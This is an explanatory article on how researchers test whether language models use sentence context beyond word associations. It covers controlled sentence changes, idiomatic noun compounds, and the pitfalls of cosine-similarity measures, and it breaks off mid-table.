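# Do language models go beyond lexical cues? Testing context sensitivity with controlled changes to sentences

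## Word vectors, context and two kinds of cue

In research on language models, context sensitivity is the degree to which what a model computes for a word depends on the text around that word. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words in running text. It does this by turning each word into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Many words have more than one meaning, so it matters whether the surrounding text affects those numbers in the right way. Aina, Gulordava and Boleda (2019), in *Putting words in context*, illustrate the problem with the noun *show*. Human readers offered *program*, *series* and *broadcast* as substitutes in a sentence about a show that "revolutionized the way America cooks and eats", and *exhibition*, *conference* and *convention* in a sentence about an annual IT show opening in Dubai.

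Handling both sentences correctly is only weak evidence that a model used the context. A model that always treats *show* as a television programme will get the first sentence right, and one that links *annual* and *IT* with trade fairs will get the second right whatever the sentence goes on to say about the show. Better evidence comes from changing one part of the sentence, keeping the rest the same, and checking whether the model's output changes when, and only when, the meaning changes. Interpreting the results requires knowing where in a model the context is used, and some models never use it.

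### One vector for each word

Word2Vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) are static models, meaning that they give a word the same vector in every sentence. Both rest on the distributional hypothesis. *Unsupervised Compositionality Prediction of Nominal Compounds* (Cordeiro, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2019) traces this hypothesis to Zellig Harris and to J. R. Firth's line "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". In one version of Word2Vec, a small neural network takes each word in a large body of text and predicts the words in a window around it. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve these predictions, and the weights attached to a word become its vector. GloVe counts how often each pair of words occurs together and compresses the logarithms of those counts into short vectors. Both methods give similar vectors to words with similar neighbours.

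After training, a word's vector is a fixed entry in a lookup table. Every occurrence of *mouse* in the training text, whether it refers to the animal or the computer device, helps shape the same vector, which ends up near words for animals and also near words for computer equipment. Expressions of several words have the same problem. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of *gold mine*, whose literal and idiomatic meanings share a single static representation regardless of the sentence.

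A static model therefore gives two senses of a word the same vector, which makes it a useful baseline. If a comparison of whole sentences shows the same pattern with GloVe as with a newer model, the pattern may not depend on context, because in GloVe it can only come from the words in the sentences.

### How context enters

A contextual model computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which does this with recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a running state forward, so its state at any word reflects that word and everything before it. ELMo runs such networks in both directions. The forward network learns to predict the next word from the words so far, and the backward network learns to predict the previous word from the words that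 follow. ELMo joins the two states end to end at each position. The joined vector covers the whole sentence, though each half covers only one side of it. In the sentence about the way America cooks and eats, which begins with *The show*, the forward half at *show* contains nothing about cooking or eating.

BERT, GPT and Llama are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to bring in context. At each layer, and for each position in the text, the model computes weights over positions, uses them to mix information from those positions, and adds the mixture to that position's existing vector. In Google's BERT, every position draws on both sides in every layer, while in OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama models, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe their smaller model and the first GPT as nearly identical in architecture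 apart from this difference.

The restriction exists because GPT learns by predicting the next word, which would be trivial if the vectors already contained information from that word. Devlin and colleagues wanted BERT to use context from both sides of a word, so they picked 15 per cent of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a blank marker, and trained the model to recover the originals from the remaining text. In our tests, a clue that comes after a word cannot change the vector at that word in a left-to-right model such as GPT or Llama.

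Transformers still contain something like a static model. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) point out that a transformer starts with a fixed vector for each entry in its vocabulary, adds information about position, and then builds the contextual vector layer by layer. They compare the fixed vector to a word's standing meaning and the contextual vector to what the word means on a particular occasion. They leave open how much of the contextual vector's meaning comes from the fixed one. The fixed vectors might be placeholders, with attention supplying all the meaning, or they might be rich in meaning that largely survives to the last layer. A vector is therefore called "contextual" because of how the model computes it, however much or little the context affects it. For example, the vectors for two occurrences of *mouse* can differ in ways that have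 little to do with whether the word means an animal or a device.

### Tokens, layers and averages

Transformers work on tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 of them, and the model builds any word outside that list from smaller pieces. Garcia, Vieira and colleagues (2021), in *Probing for idiomaticity in vector space models*, give the case of *wet blanket*, a person who spoils other people's fun, which BERT handles as *wet*, *blank* and *et*. To get one vector for the expression they average:

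v(wet blanket) = ⅓ [v(wet) + v(blank) + v(et)]

In this sum *blanket* counts twice as much as *wet*, only because of its spelling. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence gives a vector for the sentence. Averaging ignores order, so order can affect the sentence vector only if it has already affected the token vectors.

Researchers must also specify which layer a vector comes from, because each layer has its own vector for each token. The smaller BERT has 12 layers and produces vectors of 768 numbers; the larger has 24 layers and produces vectors of 1,024. ELMo has three vectors per word: one built from the word's letters alone, without context, and one from each of two recurrent layers. Garcia and colleagues, and later He and colleagues, combined the last four layers of the transformers they tested and joined all three of ELMo's vectors. The choice could matter, since earlier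 work cited by He and colleagues suggests that a transformer's first layers hold more information about the words themselves and its last layers hold more about their meaning in use.

### Lexical cues and semantic cues

A lexical cue is information carried by a word's identity or usual associations, regardless of the sentence. A semantic cue is information in the context that determines the meaning of the target, which is the word or expression being tested. This distinction is adapted from He and colleagues, who distinguish the "lexical clues" that words provide from the "semantic clues" that an idiomatic meaning requires.

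In *She plugged the mouse into her laptop*, both kinds of cue suggest the computer device. *Plugged* and *laptop* often occur near *mouse* when it has that meaning, and the event described also fits the device. The cues conflict in *The mouse had built a nest in her old laptop, under the keyboard*, where *laptop* and *keyboard* still suggest the device but building a nest makes sense only for an animal.

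The word *nest* also has strong associations, so a model might reach the right reading by giving it more weight than *laptop* and *keyboard* together. Semantic cues are conveyed by words, so we can't remove the lexical cues from a sentence and keep its meaning. But we can keep the words the same and change how they relate to each other. *She bought the mouse at the pet shop, not at the computer shop* and *She bought the mouse at the computer shop, not at the pet shop* contain exactly the same words, so any tally of associations that ignores order is the same for both. Yet most readers will picture an animal in the first and a device in the second.

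Ordinary text rarely distinguishes a model that only adds up word associations from one that works out what each sentence says. People writing about pet mice mention cages and tails, and people writing about the device mention cables and clicks. The words that usually accompany a meaning also signal it, a regularity that Word2Vec and GloVe exploit. Adding up associations would therefore give the right meaning for most ordinary occurrences of *mouse*, as would working out what the sentence says. A larger sample of the same kind of text would not help much, because the two kinds of cue overlap in the way people write. Researchers have to find or build sentences in which the cues point to different meanings.

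### Noun compounds and the scale of idiomaticity

The conflict can occur within a single expression, such as a noun compound. Here, a noun compound is a conventional expression built on a noun, usually made up of two words, a modifier and a head. In English, the head comes last. A *research lab* is a lab for research, so anyone who knows the two words can work out what the compound means. *Dutch courage* is courage that comes from drink, but a newcomer couldn't guess that from the word *Dutch*. An *eager beaver* is a keen and hard-working person. He and colleagues give "impatient rodent" as the mistaken interpretation a reader would reach by combining the usual meanings of the two words.

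Idiomaticity is the degree to which an expression's meaning cannot be derived from its component words. In a two-word compound, either word may keep its meaning. Cordeiro and colleagues contrast *flea market*, where the head (*market*) contributes most of the meaning, with *couch potato*, where the modifier (*couch*) does. Even *eager beaver*, a common example of an idiomatic compound, arguably keeps some of the meaning of *eager*.

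Garcia, Vieira and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Representations of Idiomaticity in Vector Models*, asked people to rate how literal compounds were in given sentences. For *glass ceiling*, participants judged how literally it was a ceiling, how literally it was of glass, and how far its meaning combined the meanings of its parts. Scores ran from 0 (fully idiomatic) to 5 (fully compositional). Language experts had already sorted the 280 English compounds into three classes, and the average ratings were consistent with those classes, at 0.95 for idiomatic compounds, 2.34 for partly idiomatic ones and 4.13 for compositional ones.

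The average ratings are more consistent than the individual ones. When two participants rated the same English sentences, their agreement about the whole compound was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the average for each compound correlated at 0.92 with ratings from an earlier study. Ratings also vary with the sentence: *disc jockey* received 1.2, 2.5 and 1.7 in three contexts, although it meant the same thing in all of them. Comparing a model with the average for each compound is therefore a more reliable test than comparing it with small differences between sentences.

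A few compounds have both an idiomatic and a literal meaning. A *brass ring* can be a prize or a ring made of brass, and a *fish story* can be a lie or a story about fish. The more familiar meaning can act as a lexical cue that conflicts with the context, perhaps for people as well as models. Participants rated *brass ring* as idiomatic in a sentence about drawers with brass ring pulls, where its meaning is literal. Garcia and colleagues suspected that the better-known meaning interfered, but they did not confirm this.

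### What a test can examine

A test of context sensitivity can look at a model's vectors, at its predictions or at its answers to questions.

To examine the vector, a researcher runs two sentences through the model, takes the vector at the target in each, and measures how similar they are. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It can mislead when a model's vectors cluster in a few directions. This method measures the model's representation of the target fairly directly, but it needs access to the inside of the model. He and colleagues could compare OpenAI's embeddings (vectors the company supplies for a piece of text) only for whole sentences, because the company's interface did not expose the vectors of individual words. A difference between two vectors also shows only that the model has encoded some difference in the context, which later computations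 may not use.

Language models are trained to predict words, so testing their predictions requires no added components. A left-to-right model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After *The mouse had run out of power, so she changed its*, the word *batteries* should be more probable than *bedding*; after *The mouse had made a mess, so she changed its*, *bedding* should be more probable. BERT can similarly assign probabilities to words for a blank in the middle of a sentence. The example also shows a weakness of the method, since *power* goes with *batteries* whether or not the sentence mentions a mouse. Prediction also involves a different internal state from the one that represents a word already given. Aina and colleagues distinguish the state that has processed *mouse* from the states that predict it from the neighbouring words alone. The predictive states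 may indicate that a noun for something alive should come next, but not that the noun is *mouse*.

Asking a question, such as whether the mouse in the sentence is alive, comes closest to testing what people ordinarily mean by understanding. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT further to mark the first and last word of an answer within a passage, so it could reply only with words from that passage. Llama and other generative models write the answer out. To answer from the context, a model must carry the relevant information through to its output, which a difference between vectors does not guarantee. A correct answer may still come from a default that happens to be right or from a lexical cue in the question. If the answer is wrong, the model may have failed to separate the two senses, or it may have separated them at the target word and lost the difference before producing the reply.

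## How the sentence pairs are built

In *At the pet shop she bought a mouse*, the clue to the meaning of *mouse* comes before the word, so even a left-to-right model can use it. Researchers can alter a sentence like this by changing the clue, replacing the target word, rearranging the words, or rewording the sentence without changing its meaning. Each change rules out a different explanation for a model's success, but no single change rules out all of them.

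### Same target, new context

Replacing *pet* with *computer* in *At the pet shop she bought a mouse* changes the likely meaning of *mouse* from an animal to a device. A model that uses meaning should therefore represent *mouse* differently in the two sentences. A static model can't do this, because it gives a word the same representation in every sentence. But a model that only adds up word associations can, since *pet* is associated with animals and *computer* with devices. If a model passes, then, the context affected its representation of *mouse*, but possibly only through word association. If it fails, it may still encode the distinction in its representation of another word, or in a form that the measure doesn't detect.

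Almost any change of context slightly changes the vector a model gives a word, so researchers need to know how much change to expect when the meaning stays the same. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) tested the Pythia family of left-to-right models on RAW-C, a set of English sentences in which each ambiguous word appears four times, twice with each meaning. *Lamb* is meat in *She liked the marinated lamb* and an animal in *She liked the friendly lamb*. The four sentences for each word form two pairs with the same meaning and four with different meanings. If a model uses meaning, the word's vectors should differ more in the pairs with different meanings.

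A model may also prefer one answer whatever the context. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024), a framework for testing what language models know about the everyday world, addresses this by varying both halves of an item. Suppose the shop sentences continue with either *It needed a cage* or *It needed a cable*. A model passes only if it rates the cage as more plausible after the pet shop and the cable as more plausible after the computer shop, so a model that always prefers cages will fail. A model could still pass by associating *pet* with *cage*, which is one reason *EWoK* compares the models' results with those of a baseline that ignores word order.

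### Same context, new target

Now the context stays the same and the target word changes, giving *At the pet shop she bought a rodent* or *At the pet shop she bought a parrot*. A model that uses meaning should place *mouse* nearer to *rodent* than to *parrot*. A static model may do the same, because *mouse* and *rodent* have similar neighbours in ordinary text, so a model may pass without using the context. A contextual model can fail if its word vectors include so much of the shared context that all three become similar. Tests of noun compounds use this design when they replace *eager beaver* with a phrase that means the same, or with synonyms of its separate words.

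*Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context* (Garcia, 2021) combines the two designs in one dataset. For example, *We're going to the airport by coach* has versions that replace *coach* with *bus* or *bicycle*, and other sentences use *coach* to mean a trainer. Each test item has three sentences, and a model passes if its vectors for the two target words with the same meaning are the most similar. A model with random vectors would pass a third of the time.

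In 52 English items, the same word appeared in three contexts. BERT passed 98 per cent of these and fastText, a static model, passed 31 per cent. Another 68 items compared two synonyms with a different word that shared a context with at least one of them, and here BERT passed 44 per cent and fastText 57 per cent. Either design alone would have given a misleading picture of BERT, because its vectors separated the meanings of *coach* very well but also carried so much information from the sentence that *bicycle* could end up closer to *coach* than *bus* did.

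### Same words, new order

In *At the pet shop, not the computer shop, she bought a mouse*, the mouse is an animal, but swapping *pet* and *computer* makes it a device. As with the earlier pair about the two shops, a model that uses meaning should distinguish the two versions, while one that adds up associations should treat them alike. Here both shops come before *mouse*, so the test also works for left-to-right models.

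The direction of the change also matters. The version that begins with the pet shop should give *mouse* a vector close to the one it has in the plain pet-shop sentence. A model that relied on the shop named nearest to *mouse* would also change the word's vector, but in the wrong direction. A model that fails may have trouble with the word *not* rather than with context in general.

Word order affects a word's vector even when the word's meaning stays the same. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared the vectors of words such as *cat* in *The cat chased the mouse* and *The mouse chased the cat*. In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the median cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the two occurrences was 0.22. It was 0.55 for homonyms such as *bank* used in two unrelated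 senses, so reordering alone produced about two fifths as much distance as a change of meaning.

One reordering can serve as the control for another. In *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) swapped either two whole phrases in a sentence or two stretches of the same lengths that cut across phrases. BERT's vectors changed less when the phrases stayed whole. Both swaps keep the same words, so a tally of words could not produce that result, and BERT must represent something about phrases. Testing whether a model also represents who chased whom requires sentences that swap the participants and remain grammatical.

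### New wording, same meaning

*At the pet store she purchased a mouse* means nearly the same as the original. A model that uses meaning should treat the two sentences almost identically, but one that depends on particular words may not, because *store* and *purchased* have their own associations.

A model can pass this test by ignoring the context, since a static vector for *mouse* never changes. Stability therefore counts in a model's favour only if its vector does change when the pet shop becomes a computer shop. A failure is evidence against the model only if the rewording preserved the meaning. Word order can also affect the result even when the meaning stays the same. *She bought a mouse at the pet shop* describes the same purchase, but the clue now comes after *mouse*, so a left-to-right model can't use it in the vector at that word.

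### Controls

*Pet* and *computer* differ in length and in how often people write them, and either difference could affect a model. With a large set of items, researchers can check whether these properties predict the results, as *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* does for item length and average word frequency. They can also limit the differences when choosing words. Garcia used frequent homonyms and required each replacement to leave the sentence grammatical and sensible. Otherwise, a model could pick out the odd sentence just because it was badly formed.

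Grammar can also reveal the answer in well-formed sentences. *Bear* is a noun in *The grizzly bear caught salmon* and a verb in *She couldn't bear the weight of her grief*, so a model could distinguish the two by part of speech alone. Garcia's main results cover only items whose three targets are the same part of speech. Including the mixed items raised BERT's accuracy by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

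Position and tokenisation need matching too, since both affect a transformer's vectors. In one experiment, Scott and colleagues copied vectors from one sentence into another, which required both sentences to have identical tokenisation and the same target position. They also required the model's next-token predictions to differ clearly between the two sentences. Of 190 homonym pairs, between 66 and 86 remained, depending on the model. The prediction requirement removes pairs that the model failed to tell apart, so the remaining pairs can show how a model separates two meanings, but not how often it does.

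An uninformative context helps establish a model's default. *This is a mouse* could refer to the animal or the device. If the vector for *mouse* in this sentence is much closer to the one from the computer shop than to the one from the pet shop, the model probably defaults to the device, and its success on the computer-shop sentence is weak evidence that it uses context. Uninformative words can also separate the effect of a clue from the effect of its position. Rivière and Trott put *kind of* between the clue and the noun, as in *gaseous kind of atmosphere*, to test whether the parts of the model that drew on the clue still did so when it was no longer next to the target.

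Finally, people have to confirm that the meaning changes, or stays the same, as the researchers intended. RAW-C includes human ratings of how related the two uses of a word are, from 1 (totally unrelated) to 5 (same sense), so researchers can compare degrees of difference. Garcia had other native speakers relabel samples of his sentence pairs, and their labels agreed close to perfectly with the originals, at 0.94. Several of the disagreements came from ambiguous synonyms, so he revised some sentences.

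### When the deciding word comes too late

The pair *I went to the bank for money* and *I went to the bank for fishing*, from Scott and colleagues, can't test a left-to-right model's context sensitivity by comparing its vectors at *bank*. Each vector depends only on *I went to the bank*, which is the same in both sentences, so the two vectors are identical in every layer. Their cosine similarity is 1 for GPT-2 and would also be 1 for a far more capable left-to-right model.

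The model may still have understood both sentences and may answer questions about them correctly, because the vector at *money* and every vector after it can draw on *bank*. But the model can't go back and revise the vector at *bank*. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) connects this with difficulty on garden-path sentences, whose correct reading usually depends on later words, and proposes a form of attention designed to overcome the limit.

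The simplest remedy is to put the clue before the ambiguous word, as in *For money, I went to the bank*. Rivière and Trott did this by using only the RAW-C sentence pairs with ambiguous nouns, which make up 504 of the 672 pairs. In RAW-C, the clue comes before ambiguous nouns but after ambiguous verbs, as in *broke the promise*.

Another remedy is to give the model the sentence twice and take the target's vector from the second copy, where it can reflect the whole sentence. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) tested this on sentences that began alike and differed only later. With a single copy, the vectors for the shared beginning were necessarily identical. When taken from the second copy, they usually reflected which endings were similar in meaning.

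Researchers can also take the vector from a later position. *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared these options on Word-in-Context, a benchmark that tests whether a system can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Llama 2 reached 63.6 per cent with the vector at the target and 68.1 per cent when the sentence was repeated. With a prompt that asked for the word's meaning "in one word" and the vector taken at the final colon, it reached 72.7 per cent, slightly above the larger BERT's 71.0 per cent. A good part of Llama 2's apparent weakness therefore came from where researchers took the vector, but the prompt also identified the target word, so position may not explain the whole gain.

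Using the vector at a later position can also cause problems. Springer and colleagues found that the vector at the last token worked well on their constructed sentences, but badly after they added a single random token to the end. Jin (2026), in *RSD*, compared the target with the final position in GPT-2, using distances in a simplified map of its vectors. His score is the chance that a pair with the same meaning lies closer together than a pair with different meanings, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For *drive*, the score rose from 0.58 at the target to 0.89 at the end, as expected if the words that determine its meaning come later, but for *give* it fell from 0.88 to 0.63. The samples are small, with only three same-meaning pairs for *drive*.

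The trap also affects how to read Scott and colleagues' own results. They describe taking vectors at the target word, but for one of their pairs, *I need a pen for writing* and *I need a pen for pigs*, the distance at *pen* must be zero. The next-token predictions at *pen* must also be identical, yet the pair passed their check that next-token predictions differ. The check must therefore have used a later position for this pair, and the measurements may have too.

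A less obvious version of the problem occurs with *The bank of the river was muddy* and *I need to go to the bank to deposit money*. The vectors at *bank* differ only because it follows *The* in the first sentence and *I need to go to the* in the second. The words *river* and *deposit* come after *bank*, so they don't contribute to the difference.

### Two tests of rewording

The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning from 2012, uses sentences such as *The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy*. Here *he* refers to the son, but replacing *heavy* with *weak* makes it refer to the man. In *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) altered 285 of these items in seven ways that do not affect the correct answer. They changed the tense, number, gender or voice, added a relative clause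 or an adverb, or substituted names and synonyms. Three people answered each altered item, and the majority answer counted.

The researchers measured accuracy and stability, which is the share of altered items on which a model or the human majority gave the same answer as before the change. The table shows percentages, and its last two columns are averages over the seven changes.

| | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Stability |
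|---|---|---|---|
| Word-association baseline | 54.4 | 54.2 | 96.3 |
| BERT | 61.8 | 60.4 | 81.4 |
| XLNet | 64.6 | 61.6 | 75.0 |
| RoBERTa | 69.8 | 64.3 | 79.3 |
| RoBERTa, trained on similar items | 88.4 | 87.6 | 95.2 |
| People | 97.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

BERT changed its answer on almost a fifth of the altered items. Some of those changes turned wrong answers into right ones, so most of the instability did not show up in its accuracy, which fell by less than people's did. The baseline, which picks the candidate more strongly associated with the deciding words, had the highest stability in the table but did little better than chance, so high stability alone does not show that a model performs well.

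Abdou and colleagues also hid the deciding words, which makes the two sentences of a Winograd pair identical. BERT should then have had no preference between the candidates, but it favoured the one mentioned second by 25 to 30 per cent for every kind of change except voice. In many pairs it strongly preferred the same candidate in both versions, so one of its two confident answers was wrong. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since even in 2020 training RoBERTa on about 40,000 similar items removed most of the instability.

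Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, ran a much larger test on 23 models released in 2024 and 2025. They used the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU, 1,000 reading questions from SQuAD, and the open-ended clinical questions in AMEGA. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote every item in two ways. One version replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. A grammatical parser determined which structural changes were possible.

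Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average, while changing sentence structure lowered it by 1.64. Kostić and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract linguistic competence. This is strong evidence only if the synonyms preserved the meaning, and one of their examples casts doubt on that. In a question about which approach expresses an idea of Abraham Maslow's, the correct option, *Hierarchy of needs*, became *Ladder of necessities*. *Hierarchy of needs* is the theory's established name, so even a student who knew the theory well might hesitate over the replacement. The researchers told Llama to keep technical terms, but they report no human check of the rewrites, and nobody measured how much people's scores would fall.

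In SQuAD, the instructions ruled out replacing words in the answer. The two kinds of change had more similar effects there than in MMLU. Synonyms lowered the score for overlap with the correct answer by 3.38 points, and structural changes lowered it by 2.72. This would be expected if damaged answer options caused part of the MMLU drop, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

Larger models' MMLU scores also dropped more, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. This must be partly because small models had little room to drop. Llama-3.2-1B started at 25.7 per cent on four-option questions, which is close to guessing, and dropped by 0.9 points, while GPT-OSS-120b started at 86.1 per cent and dropped by 9.7. The small effect of sentence structure also doesn't show that the models understood the rearranged sentences, because a model that ignored word order would hardly have been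 affected by the change.

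## How a change in a vector is measured

Scott and colleagues' distances for reordered sentences and for homonyms are informative because both come from the same layers of the same model. A single distance or similarity is much less informative, because two models can produce the same value for opposite reasons, and in some layers one or two of a vector's hundreds of numbers largely determine the result.

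### Cosine similarity

Each position in a vector is a dimension. For two vectors u and v with d dimensions, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the directions of the vectors. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two that point in opposite directions score −1. For large language models, *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) gives a typical range of 0 to 1.

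The formula's numerator is a sum with one term for each dimension, so a single large term can outweigh all the others. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and score 0. If we add a third dimension with the value 10 to both, their similarity becomes 100/101, or about 0.99. Even (1, 0, 10) and (−1, 0, 10), which are opposites apart from the shared 10, score 0.98. Vectors from real models often share a large value in this way.

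### Why 0.9 may say little

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) made the first broad measurement of how much context changes a word's vector. Ethayarajh explains the main difficulty in a post for the Stanford AI Lab. Suppose a model's vectors for *dog* in different sentences have an average similarity of 0.95. If unrelated words score close to 0, context has hardly changed the vector for *dog*. But if any two words score above 0.95, two occurrences of *dog* are no more alike than two words picked at random, and context has changed the vector a great deal.

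The second case is an example of anisotropy, the crowding of a model's vectors into few directions. Ethayarajh measured it as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words, which in GPT-2 was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Averaging the vectors in a sentence can make the crowding worse. *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites an average similarity of about 0.99 between averaged BERT vectors, and reports 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba, a language model that updates a running state instead of using attention. These values differ by only about 0.01, but they correspond to angles of about 8 degrees and 0.8 degrees.

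Newer models differ widely too. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) compared all pairs of about 80,000 English words, with each word given to the model without a sentence. Random pairs had higher similarity scores in Llama, OpenELM and OpenAI's embeddings than in Word2Vec, GloVe or Google's PaLM 2 embeddings. A similarity of 0.9 in one of these models therefore can't be compared directly with 0.9 in another.

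Similarity values from different layers also can't be compared directly. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), the average similarity between target words in Llama models rose sharply at the second layer, fell, stayed fairly level through the middle layers and rose again near the end. Researchers therefore commonly calculate a separate baseline for each layer. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), for example, uses 10,000 random pairs per layer.

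Strictly speaking, average similarity does not measure isotropy, the opposite of anisotropy. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* reports a 2022 objection that isotropy concerns how evenly variance is spread over all dimensions. The researchers who raised it proposed a separate measure, IsoScore. For a test of similarity, though, the average is the relevant measure, because it shows what score to expect from unrelated words.

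### Ethayarajh's measurements

Ethayarajh took sentences from a collection of sentence-similarity tests and kept words that appeared in at least five different contexts. For each word he calculated its self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between its vectors over all pairs of occurrences in a given layer. He then subtracted the baseline for that layer:

corrected self-similarity = average similarity of a word's occurrences − average similarity of random words

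A corrected self-similarity near 0 means that the vectors for two occurrences of a word are no more alike than those for two random words. In ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, this value generally fell from the lower layers to the higher ones, and it was close to 0 in GPT-2's last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that higher layers produce more context-specific vectors.

In ELMo, the vectors of words in the same sentence became more alike in higher layers. In BERT, they generally became less alike but stayed more alike than those of random words. In most layers of GPT-2, they were hardly more alike than those of random words. A word's self-similarity can therefore fall because its vector becomes more like those of the other words in its sentence, or because it changes in a direction they don't share.

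Ethayarajh also asked how well one fixed vector could replace all of a word's contextual vectors. He found the single direction that explains the most variation among them and calculated the share it explains. After subtracting the corresponding share for random words, he found an average of less than 5 per cent in every layer of all three models. He concluded that static vectors would be a poor replacement for contextual ones, even in the best case.

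The exact figure is doubtful. By his formula, the share for vectors of equal length can't be lower than their average cosine similarity. In GPT-2, even random words had a similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, yet he reports an uncorrected share of only about 30 per cent for a single word. Unequal lengths might explain some of the gap. The corrected share is also easy to misread, since it can be low even when a word's vectors have a lot in common, if those of random words have just as much in common.

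The fixed vectors from BERT's first layer beat both GloVe and fastText on six of nine tests of word similarity, analogy and categorisation. So, at least in the early layers, a word's contextual vectors retain much of the meaning it has across contexts.

### A few dimensions can control the result

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens into one term per dimension to see which dimensions produced the high baseline. They also removed the three dimensions that contributed most and checked how much of the variation in the original similarities the rest could explain.

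| Model and layer | Average similarity of random tokens | Share from the largest dimension | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec and GloVe | 0.10 to 0.13 | 3 to 11% | 95 to 99% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 30% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 23% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 15% |

The last column matters most for tests of context. A dimension with a large but constant value, like the 10 in the earlier example, raises all similarities but leaves the order of the pairs largely intact. Subtracting a baseline can remove most of that increase. But if a large dimension also varies from token to token, it affects which pairs count as similar. In BERT's layer 11, the similarities calculated without the top three dimensions were almost unrelated to the original ones. In earlier layers, removing the top dimensions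 often had much less effect.

These dimensions often responded to features unrelated to meaning, especially full stops and the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. So if *mouse* is the first word of one test sentence and the fifth word of another, its vector may change sharply for reasons unrelated to whether it means the animal or the device.

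Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's analysis after removing the five dimensions that contributed most to similarity in each layer. The average similarity between random words then never exceeded 0.25, and self-similarity stayed high in all layers of all the models. Much of the apparent loss of word identity in GPT-2's last layer therefore came from these few dimensions. Higher layers may still use context more, but the steep fall in self-similarity is weak evidence that they do.

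The problem persists, though its size depends on the model. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest values in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, while those in Llama-3-8B reach only 30 to 40. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds these extreme values in fixed dimensions, mainly at the start of the text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. The vector for a noun in the middle of a sentence may not contain the largest of them, but an average over the whole sentence will include them.

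### Movement and meaning

Even a perfectly corrected measure would show only how far a vector moves. The words with the lowest self-similarity in ELMo included *and*, *of*, *the* and *to*, which have few senses but appear in a wide variety of sentences. If the models used one vector per sense, the vector for *the* would hardly vary. Ethayarajh inferred that most of the variation comes from the variety of contexts a word appears in, not from its number of senses.

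The models may still separate senses. The vectors for *mouse* could form one cluster for the animal and another for the device, with plenty of variation inside each. BERT's high score on Garcia's same-word items suggests something like this, but we can't tell from a large average change whether the clusters exist.

Mahajan and colleagues tried to compare kinds of change directly. They chose 1,200 words and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of sentences containing them. In some pairs, the second sentence replaced a word before the chosen one with a synonym or antonym, and in others it added a negation. The researchers expected the chosen word's vector to move more for antonyms and negations, because these reverse what the sentence says, but no model clearly showed this.

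The result is less damaging than it looks. Changing *She bought a cheap mouse* to *She bought an expensive mouse* changes the meaning of the sentence but not the meaning of *mouse*, so there is no obvious reason for the vector for *mouse* to move far. Mahajan and colleagues also measured raw angles in the last layer, where a few dimensions can dominate the angle.

### Affinity and Scaled Similarity

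A comparison of two replacements in the same sentence avoids some of these problems. He and colleagues proposed two such measures for their noun compounds. They replace the compound with another expression, take the vector of each expression in its sentence, and calculate the cosine similarity, written here as sim. Affinity is the difference between two of these similarities:

Affinity(A, B | target) = sim(A, target) − sim(B, target)

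A positive value means that the target is closer to A, and a negative one that it is closer to B. Scaled Similarity uses a random replacement R to set the bottom of the scale:

Scaled Similarity(A | target) = [sim(A, target) − sim(R, target)] / [1 − sim(R, target)]

A replacement no closer than the random one scores 0, and an identical vector scores 1. To obtain R, He and colleagues matched each compound with five two-word expressions of similar frequency.

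*Grey matter*, an informal term for the brain, shows how the measures work. The table gives the average similarities over three sentences.

| Replacement for *grey matter* | Llama 2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| *brain* | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| *silvery material* | 0.69 | 0.91 |
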